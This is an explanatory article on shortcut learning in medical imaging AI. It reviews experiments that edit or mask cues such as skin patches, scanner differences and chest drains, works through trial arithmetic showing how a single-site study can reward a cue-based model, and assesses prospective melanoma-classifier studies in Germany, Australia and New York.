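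| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch (specificity) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed (specificity) | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch (sensitivity) | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch added (sensitivity) | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Adding a patch cut the number of cancers that the original classifier detected from about 320 to 69. Removing patches had a smaller effect, and the classifier still recognised most of the benign lesions without them. It seems to have used both the patches and information from the lesion.

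Comparing images from different patients can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a cue. The original classifier had a specificity of 99.9% on benign images with patches but 53.7% on benign images that had never had one, a gap of 46 percentage points. Removing the patches from the first group lowered specificity by only 21 points. More than half of the gap therefore probably has another cause, and Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may appear beside lesions that are more obviously benign.

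This reasoning assumes that inpainting doesn't itself affect the score. The researchers tested this by inpainting random areas of images without patches. The classifier's sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0% and its specificity rose slightly, so inpainting shifted its output slightly towards benign. Inpainting therefore could not have caused the large shift towards malignancy when the patches were removed, and may have hidden a small part of it. In a few images, the random area included ruler marks, and the malignancy score fell when they were removed. This is weak evidence about rulers, but it comes from editing the same image, and the original ruler story had no such test.

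The most surprising result is that adding a patch to malignant images reduced the retrained classifier's sensitivity by about 33 points. Its training images contained no patches, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. The scores did not fall in this way when the researchers filled the same areas with artificial skin, so the classifier was apparently reacting to the unfamiliar object rather than to the loss of something important underneath.

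The original classifier's drop of about 70 points may therefore also include a reaction to a pasted object. Simply subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because patches were not new to the original classifier, but the comparison is a reason for caution about experiments that only add things. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) included a similar check. The researchers inserted ruler marks and black frames, which occur in skin datasets, and red circles, which do not. They added objects because they considered removing them very complicated.

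### Hiding the anatomy

Experiments with ink, bars and patches test cues that someone had already noticed. Masking requires less prior knowledge because researchers only need to know where the signs of disease should be. They hide that area and check whether a model can still make the diagnosis. *CAMEO* cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the images.

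Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They hid the lungs in some versions of the images and everything except the lungs in others, then trained a separate set of models on each version. In the most drastic version without lungs, they hid an entire rectangle around them. Models trained and tested on these images still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, their lowest result.

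The researchers also built a metadata baseline from the patient's year of birth, sex and X-ray projection. It reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the borders of the images evidently contained more information than these three facts. A radiology resident with five years' experience could make little use of that information, finding only two of the 35 instances of the conditions in images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still partly visible because the mask followed the outline of the lungs.

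The AUC of 0.74 shows that information about pneumonia is available outside the lungs, but not that a model trained on whole images uses it. A model trained on images with the lungs masked can learn only from what remains, while a model trained on whole images may rely on the lungs instead of the borders. Some of the remaining information may also be medically relevant, such as fluid that extends beyond the mask.

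Another result comes closer to showing that models use information outside the lungs. When Sourget and colleagues tested models trained on whole X-rays on masked ones, the models did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. For three conditions, their performance on the lungs alone was near or below chance. This is hard to explain if the models rely mainly on the lungs. But lungs on a blank background look very different from the training images, and the artificial edges may have reduced performance. Performance recovered when the researchers also showed a wide margin around the lungs, which could mean that the models needed information from the margin or that the cut edges no longer ran through the important area.

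Masking can also miss a cue inside the area that doctors examine. In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, the models had an AUC of 0.58 or lower, which is close to chance. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the masks for only one group, healthy or diseased, the AUC of the models trained on the disc alone reached 1.0. These models were very sensitive to the size of the visible disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

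### Building a cue into the training data

Researchers can also add a cue to the training data by choosing which patients to include, to see whether a model will learn a shortcut when one is available. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast*, using breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients at one hospital. The model had to distinguish image slices that contained a tumour from slices that did not.

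In one version of the training data, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation data, which the researchers used to choose the best model, followed the same pattern. The final test used randomly selected patients, so the scanner no longer predicted whether a slice had a tumour.

Two types of network reached 99% accuracy on the validation data but only 52% and 55% on the final test. Networks trained on fewer images but without the planted cue reached 77% and 79%, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got similar results each time. They note that people cannot tell the two scanners' images apart by eye, so a doctor checking the data would probably not have noticed the cue.

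Image orientation was just as strong a cue. When the researchers tied the label to whether images were upside down, accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. Cues unrelated to how the image was taken or displayed had less influence. When the researchers tied the label to patients' ethnicity, accuracy fell from 85% to 72% and from 81% to 71%. Accuracy did not fall when they tied the label to the type of surgery patients were scheduled to have. Apparently, a correlation in the data creates a strong shortcut only if the model can easily detect the cue. The link between scanner and disease is rarely perfect in hospital data, so these results show that models can use such cues but don't measure how often they do.

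Boland and colleagues trained networks on images with a planted cue, either a red square or noise spread across the whole picture. The noise affected predictions in the networks' early layers and the square in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues tried to use this pattern to recognise real cues. They attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network to see whether chest drains behaved like the square and scanner differences like the noise.

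For pneumothorax, the predictions did begin to separate late, at the thirteenth of 16 blocks. However, they separated mainly between patients with and without pneumothorax, which would also happen if the network recognised the disease itself at that depth. Among patients without pneumothorax, the classifiers were more confident when a drain was present. The study measured confidence as a prediction's distance from 0.5, so this does not show whether the drain moved predictions towards pneumothorax or away from it.

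The evidence about scanners was weaker still. Confidence rose early for pneumothorax in the Spanish images, as it had with noise, but one manufacturer's test images included only four patients with the disease. That manufacturer's images also had an "R" marker in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues say they could not tell which kind of cue the model was using. They did not edit the drains or markers in any image. Painting out the drains in a few hundred X-rays would give a more direct answer than the layer patterns.

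### Taking the image away

Large multimodal models answer written questions about images, so the wording of a question can also be a cue. The simplest test is to ask the question without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models this way on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

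Many of these questions describe the patient's history, and a good doctor might answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians said could not be answered without it. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy without the image fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The original options had evidently helped the model guess, possibly because it had seen the questions in training. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the best response.

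*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This percentage makes them look less reliant on the images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on five-option questions would keep a quarter of its accuracy by guessing at random.

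In the same study, a small text-only model was trained on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain a lot of information about the answers. As with masked X-rays, this does not prove that a model uses that information when it also has the image.

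Some question sets are much harder to answer without the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model answered 55.3% of chest X-ray questions correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%.

Replacing an image is a more direct test of whether a model uses it than removing it, because the model still has a picture to examine. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The image clearly influenced the model, because it chose the newly correct answer about half the time. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers, nearly all of which were wrong for the new images. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model relied on learned pairings of images and answers, but they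 acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

Models differ widely in how much they rely on the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions that required them. Accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points in the most affected of four models and by 2.4 points in the least affected.

### Limits of changing the cue

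Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can edit it. Rulers and ink are easy to see, but the difference between two MRI scanners may be invisible and spread over the whole image. Masking can show that there is useful information outside the diseased area, but it doesn't identify that information, and it leaves cues inside the area untouched.

Edits can also change more than researchers intend, especially edits made with generative models. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built an image generator with separate settings for seven features that dermatologists look for. Turning up the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, as measured by a separate model, but it also increased another feature, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. If a classifier's melanoma score rises after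 such an edit, the veil may be the cause.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether their method could identify what a classifier used by applying it to classifiers they had trained to detect one known feature. The method failed its first test, partly because the training images for one classifier differed more in other features than in the intended one. After the researchers matched the images on the other features, the method identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers. They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma, but edits still produced statistically significant changes in their scores. A significant change in score is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless it is clearly larger than the change in a model trained on shuffled diagnoses.

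Knowing precisely how much a model relies on a cue is not enough to predict how many patients it will misdiagnose. A large change in the score may leave the diagnosis the same, as in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 marker swap, where neither image crossed the 50% threshold. The number of errors also depends on how often the cue appears and in which patients. In the ink study, marking every nevus (harmless mole) raised the false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points. If a clinic with similar patients inked one in ten harmless moles before photographing them, it could expect about four extra false alarms per 100 harmless moles. It could expect none if it took the photographs first.

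## Why a trial at one site can reward a shortcut

A trial's result depends on how often the cue appears in patients with and without the disease. A trial at one hospital enrols patients as they arrive, so if the cue usually accompanies the disease there, few patients in the trial will have one without the other. A model that relies on the cue can then outperform one that detects the disease itself.

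### A trial with 1,000 patients

Let d stand for whether a patient has the disease and s for whether the image contains the cue. Together they divide the patients into four groups, and a model's accuracy in a trial is a sum over those groups:

accuracy = Σ P(d, s) × P(correct | d, s)

P(d, s) is the share of patients in group (d, s), which varies by hospital. P(correct | d, s) is the share of that group that the model classifies correctly. The trial's accuracy is the average of P(correct | d, s) weighted by P(d, s), so many combinations of group results produce the same accuracy.

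Suppose a hospital enrols 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The cue appears in 90% of the images from diseased patients and 10% of those from healthy ones. Model A detects the disease itself, with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% whether or not the cue is there. Model B flags every image that contains the cue and no others.

| Patients | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
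|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and cue | 180 | 153 | 180 |
| Disease, no cue | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Cue, no disease | 80 | 68 | 0 |
| Neither | 720 | 612 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 900 |

Model B is right about 50 more patients than model A, although it gets all 100 discordant patients wrong and model A gets 85 of them right. Model B is right where model A is wrong for 135 patients, and the reverse is true for 85. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one trial in a thousand, so the result would look convincing. Enrolling more patients from the same hospital would only make B's lead more certain.

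Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately doesn't solve the problem. Model B scores 90% on both, and a model that ignored the cue and detected the disease itself could do the same. If both models gave only yes-or-no answers, both would also have an AUC of 0.90. But the model that ignored the cue would get 90 of the discordant patients right, while Model B would get none of them right.

High enough accuracy does rule out complete dependence on the cue. Discordant patients make up 10% of this trial, so a model that gets them all wrong can score at most 90%. A model that scores 95% must get at least half of them right. This check weakens as the link between cue and disease gets closer. If only 1% of patients were discordant, a model could get them all wrong and still score 99%.

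Now suppose the hospital changes a routine, so that the cue still appears in 26% of images but is no longer related to the disease. Model B flags 26% of diseased patients and 26% of healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 26% and its specificity is 74%, the same as if it flagged 26% of patients at random. It still classifies about 644 patients correctly, because most patients are healthy and it flags few of them. Flagging nobody would be correct for 800 patients, and Model A is still correct for 850.

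Model B's accuracy equals the share of patients who are concordant, so it beats model A at any hospital where fewer than 15% of patients are discordant and loses where more than 15% are. A trial at any one hospital would correctly show which model was more accurate there, but not which model detects the disease.

### Shortcuts as learned prevalences

Few real models depend on a cue as completely as model B. Most can probably also detect some signs of the disease, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) offers an account of how a model combines the two. Ordinary training tends to make a model's scores match the frequency of disease within each patient group the model can recognise. If 70% of the training patients with chest drains have a pneumothorax, the model's scores for patients with drains will average about 70%. On this account, a shortcut is a separate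 starting prevalence that the model has learned for each group. Zech and colleagues had similarly suggested that their jointly trained pneumonia model adjusted its predictions to each hospital's pneumonia rate.

In the example hospital, 180 of the 260 patients with the cue have the disease (69%), compared with 20 of the 740 without it (2.7%). Suppose model C looks for the same sign of disease as model A but also uses the cue, and combines the two correctly. Its scores are easiest to calculate using odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. For patients with the cue, the odds start at 180 to 80, or 2.25. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7, and not seeing it divides them by the same number. Model C's scores are as follows:

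| | Sign of disease seen | No sign seen |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 93% | 28% |
| Cue absent | 14% | 0.5% |

If model C flags patients who score above 50%, it flags only those with both the cue and the sign. It classifies 941 of the 1,000 patients correctly, and no model using only the cue and the sign can do better at this hospital. Its AUC is 0.96, compared with 0.85 for model A. But it misses all 20 diseased patients without the cue, because even those with the sign score only 14%.

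Kina and Petersen's remedy is to recalculate the scores as though the disease were equally common with and without the cue. They divide a patient's odds by the odds of disease in that patient's group, then multiply by the odds at a common reference prevalence. With a reference of 20%, model C's scores become 59% for patients with the sign and 4% for patients without it, whether or not the cue is present. Model B would give every patient 20%, because it has no information apart from the cue.

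They tested a version of this on Stanford chest X-rays. In the training data, three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others did not. A standard network reached an AUC of 0.995 on patients who fit this pattern (concordant) and 0.23 on those who did not (discordant). The second figure is far worse than chance and means that patients with a drain but no pneumothorax usually scored higher than patients with an undrained pneumothorax. Similarly, model C gives 28% to a patient with only the cue and 14% to one with only the sign.

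After recalibration, the AUC was 0.73 for both concordant and discordant patients. The concordant AUC had fallen considerably, although Kina and Petersen describe both AUCs as increasing. Model C's AUC would likewise fall from 1.0 to 0.85 on concordant patients and rise from 0 to 0.85 on discordant ones.

The result fits the theory well, but the test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from software that made mistakes. Recalibration also leaves the order of patients within each group unchanged, so the network must already have had information that separated sick from healthy patients with the same drain status. That information may have been signs of pneumothorax, as Kina and Petersen conclude, but it could also have included other cues. In two foundation models, recalibration left the AUC higher on discordant patients (0.87 and 0.89) than on concordant ones (0.76 and 0.73),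 which suggests that it overcorrected. The method also requires knowing what the cue is and whether each new patient has it.

This remedy would look like a failure in a trial at the original hospital. After recalibration, model C makes the same decisions as model A, so its score drops from 941 correct to 850. A developer who used such a trial to choose between the two versions would keep the one with the shortcut.

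### Randomising access to the model

Randomisation is the usual protection against misleading associations in medicine, but it does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose researchers enrol 2,000 patients and randomly assign half of them to doctors who see model B's output. On average, each arm will have 200 diseased patients and 260 with the cue. Because of this balance, a difference in outcomes between the arms is due to the model and not to one arm having sicker patients.

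But each arm will also have about 180 patients with both the disease and the cue, because randomising access to the model doesn't change the link between them. Model B's flags will therefore be as accurate in this trial as they were in the accuracy study.

Randomising doctors or whole hospitals has the same limitation. A trial with many hospitals may include some where the cue and the disease are unrelated, but that depends on which hospitals are chosen, not on the randomisation. Some cues also stay linked to the disease across hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues found with patient positioning in their COVID-19 data.

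### When an outcome trial can notice

A randomised trial, unlike an accuracy study, measures whether doctors make better decisions with the model than without it. If they already know about the cue, model B's flag gives them no new information. Suppose a doctor sees the cue and knows that 69% of patients who have it are ill. Model B flags all of these patients, so the chance of disease after the flag is still 69%. A model that was 90% accurate in an earlier study would then bring no benefit in the trial, and the difference between the two results might lead someone to investigate.

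This assumes that the doctor knows what model B responds to. A doctor who doesn't may treat its result as an independent second opinion, and so count the presence or absence of the cue twice. For a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The doctor has already raised the odds from 0.25 to 2.25 because of the cue, and now raises them again to 20.25, a 95% chance of disease, when the true chance is still 69%. For a patient without the cue, the doctor's estimate falls from the correct 2.7% to 0.3% when model B doesn't raise a flag.

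Double counting changes what happens to patients only if it moves a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease across the threshold for acting. Suppose doctors give a risky treatment only when that chance is above 90%. None of the 260 patients with the cue would qualify on this evidence without the model, but all of them would with it, including 80 who are healthy. Or suppose doctors order a follow-up scan whenever the chance is above 1%. They would then cancel the scans of the 740 patients Model B doesn't flag, 20 of whom have the disease. A trial could detect either kind of harm. But if doctors act whenever the chance is above 50%, double counting changes no decisions, and the trial would show no difference.

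In the hip-fracture simulation by Badgeley and colleagues, double counting reduced the model's benefit but did not eliminate it. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.79 from the patient's details alone. When the researchers added hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC was 0.87 without the image score, 0.90 with double counting and 0.91 with joint learning. A trial comparing doctors with and without such a model might therefore show a benefit and not reveal the problem.

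The AUC is also a poor measure of double counting because it doesn't measure overconfidence. In the example, the doctor's estimates move from 69% to 95% and from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order.

Real radiologists appear to make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess past chest X-ray cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. In the statistical model that best explained the answers, radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading and gave it too little weight.

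Giving the model less weight does not reliably correct for double counting. Suppose a doctor who knows about the cue halves the weight, in log odds, that each flag would carry as independent evidence. For a patient with the cue, a flag from model B raises the doctor's estimate from 69% to 87%, when it should have stayed at 69%. A flag from model A raises it to 84%, when it should have reached 93%. The doctor trusts model B too much and model A too little, and can't correct both errors without knowing what each model uses.

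Agarwal and colleagues' results also show why a trial with no overall benefit is weak evidence of a shortcut. The AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The AI and the radiologists used the same X-rays, so their information would have overlapped even if the AI had used only signs of disease. Performance improved when the AI's predictions were very confident and worsened when they were uncertain, and about half of the radiologists improved. A hospital trial could find no benefit because of the same mixture of gains and losses, because doctors ignored the model, or because the sample was too small.

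A trial can show a benefit even if the model doesn't detect the disease, because the model may rely on cues that doctors can't see, such as a subtle difference between two scanners. If the hospital sends its sicker patients to one of the scanners, model B gives the radiologist new information.

Suppose one radiologist reads all 1,000 images. In random order, a diseased patient's image comes about 500th on average. If the radiologist reads the 260 flagged images first, the diseased patients' average position improves to about 180th. A trial would record much faster diagnosis, and the improvement would be real. The information behind it originally came from the staff who chose each patient's scanner. The 20 diseased patients without the cue would wait longer than in random order, at about 630th on average, but they would hardly affect the trial's overall result.

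### Whether a lasting cue is a fault

If model B shortens the wait at this hospital and the cue will remain, using the cue may be reasonable. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that human experts use such information too. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist wants to know where on the body a biopsy came from. If a model can infer these things from its input, they write, "there is no reason why it shouldn't use them". They expect that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could ruin a model's performance.

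Others reject the idea that a model has to work everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, calls this requirement "a bit misplaced", except for models that use biology alone. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) proposes replacing testing elsewhere with repeated testing at the hospital that uses the model.

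The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers object to spurious correlations. The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% of the papers relied on the statistical definition, in which a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal.

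Model B would pass some of these tests and fail others. It works on new patients at its own hospital, and a radiologist who knew about the cue might use it too, but the cue has no direct relevance to the disease. Bell and Wang note that a correlation can be useful without being causal. For example, the brightness of the night can help predict the tide, because both depend on the phase of the moon. They add that researchers rarely say which new settings a correlation should hold in, and that no correlation can hold in every setting. This partly supports the objection, because the criticism that model B does not generalise is incomplete until someone names a place or time in which the hospital needs it to work.

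A better reply is that model B, though more accurate than model A, may add nothing to what staff already do, even at the original hospital. Model A misses 30 diseased patients there and model B only 20, but their usefulness depends on which patients they miss. Suppose staff already investigate everyone who has the cue and so find 180 of the 200 diseased patients themselves. Model A would find 17 of the other 20, but would also raise 108 false alarms among the healthy patients without the cue. Model B would find none of the 20.

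Double counting also weakens the comparison with human experts. A radiologist who knows why a colleague ordered the X-ray uses that fact once. If the model has already inferred it from the image and the radiologist adds it again, their combined judgement can be worse than the radiologist's alone. Removing the cue's effect from the score would avoid this. With Kina and Petersen's adjustment, model C's score would reflect only the sign of disease, and a doctor who then took the cue into account would reach the correct estimate of 93% for a patient with both the sign and the cue.

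Lasko and colleagues also want to separate the two kinds of information, but keep both. They propose one model for how a hospital records its patients and another for how the disease behaves. Their best example is a system by de Fauw and colleagues for retinal scans, in which one network maps the layers of tissue and another uses the map to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. An initial model made errors in 5.5% of cases on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. With the two-part system, retraining only the mapping network on images from the new scanner reduced the error rate to 3%.

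The objection also assumes that the cue will last, but using the model may change that. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a place at a particular time, so a model can fail at the hospital that trained it once practices there change. They discuss a 1997 model that used patient records, not images, to predict who would survive pneumonia. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction was sound as long as hospitals kept doing this. If doctors had used it to decide that patients with asthma could safely go home, those patients would have lost the care that made them more likely to survive.

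Zech and colleagues found a scanner difference between two departments at Mount Sinai. Imaging cues like this one could disappear in a similar way. Suppose staff at the example hospital send sicker patients to one scanner, then become less careful about it because they expect the model to sort the patients. The share of diseased patients with the cue might fall from 90% to 60%, and the share of healthy patients with it might rise from 10% to 17.5%. Model B would then get 780 of every 1,000 patients right instead of 900, fewer than model A. It would still flag 260, so a hospital that tracked only the number of flags would not notice the drop in accuracy.

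Doctors also change how they respond to a model. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The fall in rejections alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the tool was usually right or had stopped checking it as carefully.

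Such a change could matter a great deal for a model with a shortcut. If the same rates applied to model B's 260 flags, radiologists would reject 78 of them at first and 31 later. Even if every rejection were correct, they would accept 2 false alarms at first and 49 later. A trial that ended after a few months would miss most of this increase.

Repeated local testing is a reasonable response to such changes. It would probably catch a decline in model B's accuracy if the hospital kept collecting reliable diagnoses, but only after some patients had received worse care. It also would not reveal a shortcut that kept working, because every new round of tests would contain the same link between cue and disease.

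The objection is strongest when a model acts without a doctor, because nobody is there to count the same information twice. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous model can benefit from details about the patient and the hospital, and that it is then "inconsequential" whether anyone knows it uses them. If such a cue also comes from a habit that the model doesn't influence, it is hard to argue that the model should ignore it.

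Model C shows how much a hospital might give up by insisting. At a threshold of 50%, it raises 108 fewer false alarms than model A but misses 17 more diseased patients, all of them without the cue. The hospital could reduce these misses by lowering the threshold to 10%. Model C would then find 197 of the 200 diseased patients, compared with 170 for model A, and raise 188 false alarms instead of 120. For a disease that is dangerous to miss and cheap to rule out, many hospitals would prefer model C if they had good reason to think the cue would continue to accompany the disease.

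## What completed prospective studies and trials can and cannot tell us

Researchers usually design prospective studies of imaging models to measure accuracy, not to look for shortcuts. Whether a study could have exposed a shortcut depends on which cues were in its images, whether the researchers excluded or recorded them, and whether they compared results with and without them. Skin lesions are a useful first example because researchers have tested one commercial product, Moleanalyzer Pro, both on images with added cues and on patients in clinics.

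### One melanoma model in two countries

In the experiments by Winkler and colleagues, this product line flagged many more harmless moles when ink or a certain type of scale bar was beside them. Julia Winkler also led *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023), a prospective study of whether the product helps dermatologists. It took place at Heidelberg University's dermatology department and a private practice, according to HCPLive's *Dermatologists Working with Convolutional Neural Networks Showed Improvement in Melanoma Identification*.

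The 22 dermatologists found 228 suspicious lesions, of which 38 were melanomas. They estimated how likely each lesion was to be malignant and decided whether to remove it. They then saw the model's score and could revise both judgements. With the score, they detected all the melanomas and chose to remove 84 harmless moles instead of 104. No comparison group took a second look without the score, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

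The study's abstract gives no rule about ink or scale bars and no results split by them. A few images with ink would barely change the overall figures. Suppose 10 of the 190 harmless moles had ink beside them. At the rate seen in the ink experiment, the model would raise about four extra false alarms, lowering its specificity by two percentage points. For comparison, the confidence interval for the dermatologists' specificity with the model was about 10 points wide.

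The study could also detect false alarms more reliably than missed melanomas. Pathologists examined 125 of the lesions, and the diagnoses of the other 103 came from follow-up and expert consensus. If a cue had lowered a melanoma's score and the dermatologist had also judged the lesion harmless, the study might have counted the melanoma as a mole.

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested the same product at two skin-cancer clinics in Queensland, Australia. Doctors photographed and then biopsied 373 lesions they suspected were melanomas. They requested the model's score only after the consultation, so it could not affect care, as in shadow running. Pathologists found that 114 of the lesions were melanomas.

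| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dermatologists alone | 84.2% | 72.1% | 0.895 |
| German dermatologists with the model | 100% | 83.7% | 0.968 |
| Model alone, Gold Coast clinic | 61.5% | 55.1% | 0.615 |
| Model alone, Townsville clinic | 66.7% | 52.0% | 0.602 |

The German rows report the dermatologists' performance and the Australian rows report the model's, so they are not directly comparable. But the model alone was also more accurate than the dermatologists alone in Germany, while in Australia it was only slightly better than guessing. A different threshold would not have helped much in Australia, because the AUC was low too.

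Miller and colleagues split their results by clinic and by stage of melanoma, but not by the presence of ink or rulers, and they report no rule about either. Ink is unlikely to be the main reason the model missed 42 of the 114 melanomas in Australia. In the earlier experiment, ink raised the model's scores, which would cause more false alarms but fewer missed melanomas.

The Australian lesions may have been harder to classify. The German dermatologists had initially wanted to remove only 55% of the harmless moles, while the Australian doctors were worried enough to biopsy every lesion in the study. Three quarters of the Australian melanomas were also at the earliest stage, confined to the top layer of the skin. But that can explain only some of the missed melanomas, since the model also missed 8 of the 29 more advanced ones. Miller and colleagues suspect that the images used to train the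 model don't suit the Australian population. The results are a good reason for these clinics not to rely on the model, but they don't show whether it did worse because a shortcut it had relied on no longer worked.

### Keeping marks out of the picture

In a larger German study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), Heinlein, Maron and colleagues collected images of 1,910 suspected melanomas at eight hospitals. They tried to keep shortcut cues out of the images by telling the dermatologists who took them to avoid known artefacts such as skin markings.

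Keeping ink out of the images is a sensible way to protect accuracy, and a clinic can do the same by photographing lesions before marking them. But without any inked lesions, the study can't show whether the model relies on ink, and its accuracy figures may not apply to clinics that mark the skin first. The instruction also covered only artefacts that the researchers already knew about.

The model was ADAE, an open-source program that won an international melanoma-detection competition in 2020. The researchers used one hospital's images to set the threshold and tested the model on 1,571 lesions from the other seven. ADAE had a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 67.3%, compared with 73.4% and 82.8% for the dermatologists who had examined the patients.

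Heinlein and colleagues also published results for each hospital and each combination of camera and dermatoscope (the magnifier used to examine skin). These results allow a partial check for the problem in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, where the pooled AUC was much higher than the AUC at either hospital. ADAE's pooled AUC was 0.916, and its AUCs for the three equipment combinations were 0.903, 0.943 and 0.912. Recognising the equipment can't help a model rank patients who were all photographed with the same type, so ADAE's overall score evidently did not come from doing so.

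However, the study was not a demanding test of that shortcut. Melanomas made up 38% to 48% of the lesions photographed with each combination, so recognising the equipment would have helped very little. A model that relied on it could have performed about as well.

ADAE's specificity was 33.3% at one hospital, compared with 68.4% at the others. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that the hospital's patients may explain this, because they were slightly older, tended to have lighter skin, and had larger lesions and more lesions without pigment. The lesions without pigment cannot explain the low specificity, because across the whole test ADAE's specificity was slightly higher for these lesions (71.0%) than for pigmented ones (67.1%).

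Larger lesions are a better explanation. ADAE's specificity was 43.7% overall for lesions over 15 mm across. The dermatologists' specificity was also lowest at this hospital, at 59.3%, which suggests that its lesions were harder to judge. Only 27 of the hospital's lesions were not melanomas, so ADAE's true specificity there could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 52%. An unnoticed cue could have contributed, but the published figures give no particular reason to think so.

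The study also collected data that could reveal whether the model relies on how a picture is taken. The dermatologists photographed every lesion six times, varying the angle, the position and whether the light was polarised. Heinlein and colleagues averaged the model's six scores to improve accuracy. Comparing the scores would show how much they vary for the same lesion, but separating the effect of the light from that of the angle would require a record of how each photograph was taken.

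### ADAE in New York

*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested ADAE at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The study enrolled 435 patients with 603 lesions that dermatologists had decided to biopsy. ADAE detected 92 of the 95 melanomas, with a specificity of 37.4%. Its AUC was 0.857, almost the same as its 0.854 on competition images with diagnoses confirmed by pathology.

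Marchetti and colleagues write that the prospective design "may have mitigated" Clever Hans bias, another name for shortcut learning. This claim has some merit because all the lesions came from one institution with a standard imaging routine, whereas the early COVID-19 datasets took sick and healthy patients from different sources. Every lesion was also due for biopsy, so a mark that staff add to all such lesions could not have helped the model tell them apart.

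But the same design cannot show how ADAE would respond to such a mark if only some lesions had it. The agreement between the two AUCs is also weak evidence against a shortcut. Some of the competition's test images came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, and ADAE won partly by doing well on them, so cues specific to that hospital could have helped it in both tests. Its AUC of 0.898 in Germany, without averaging over several photographs, is more reassuring, because it suggests that ADAE did not depend on cues found only in New York.

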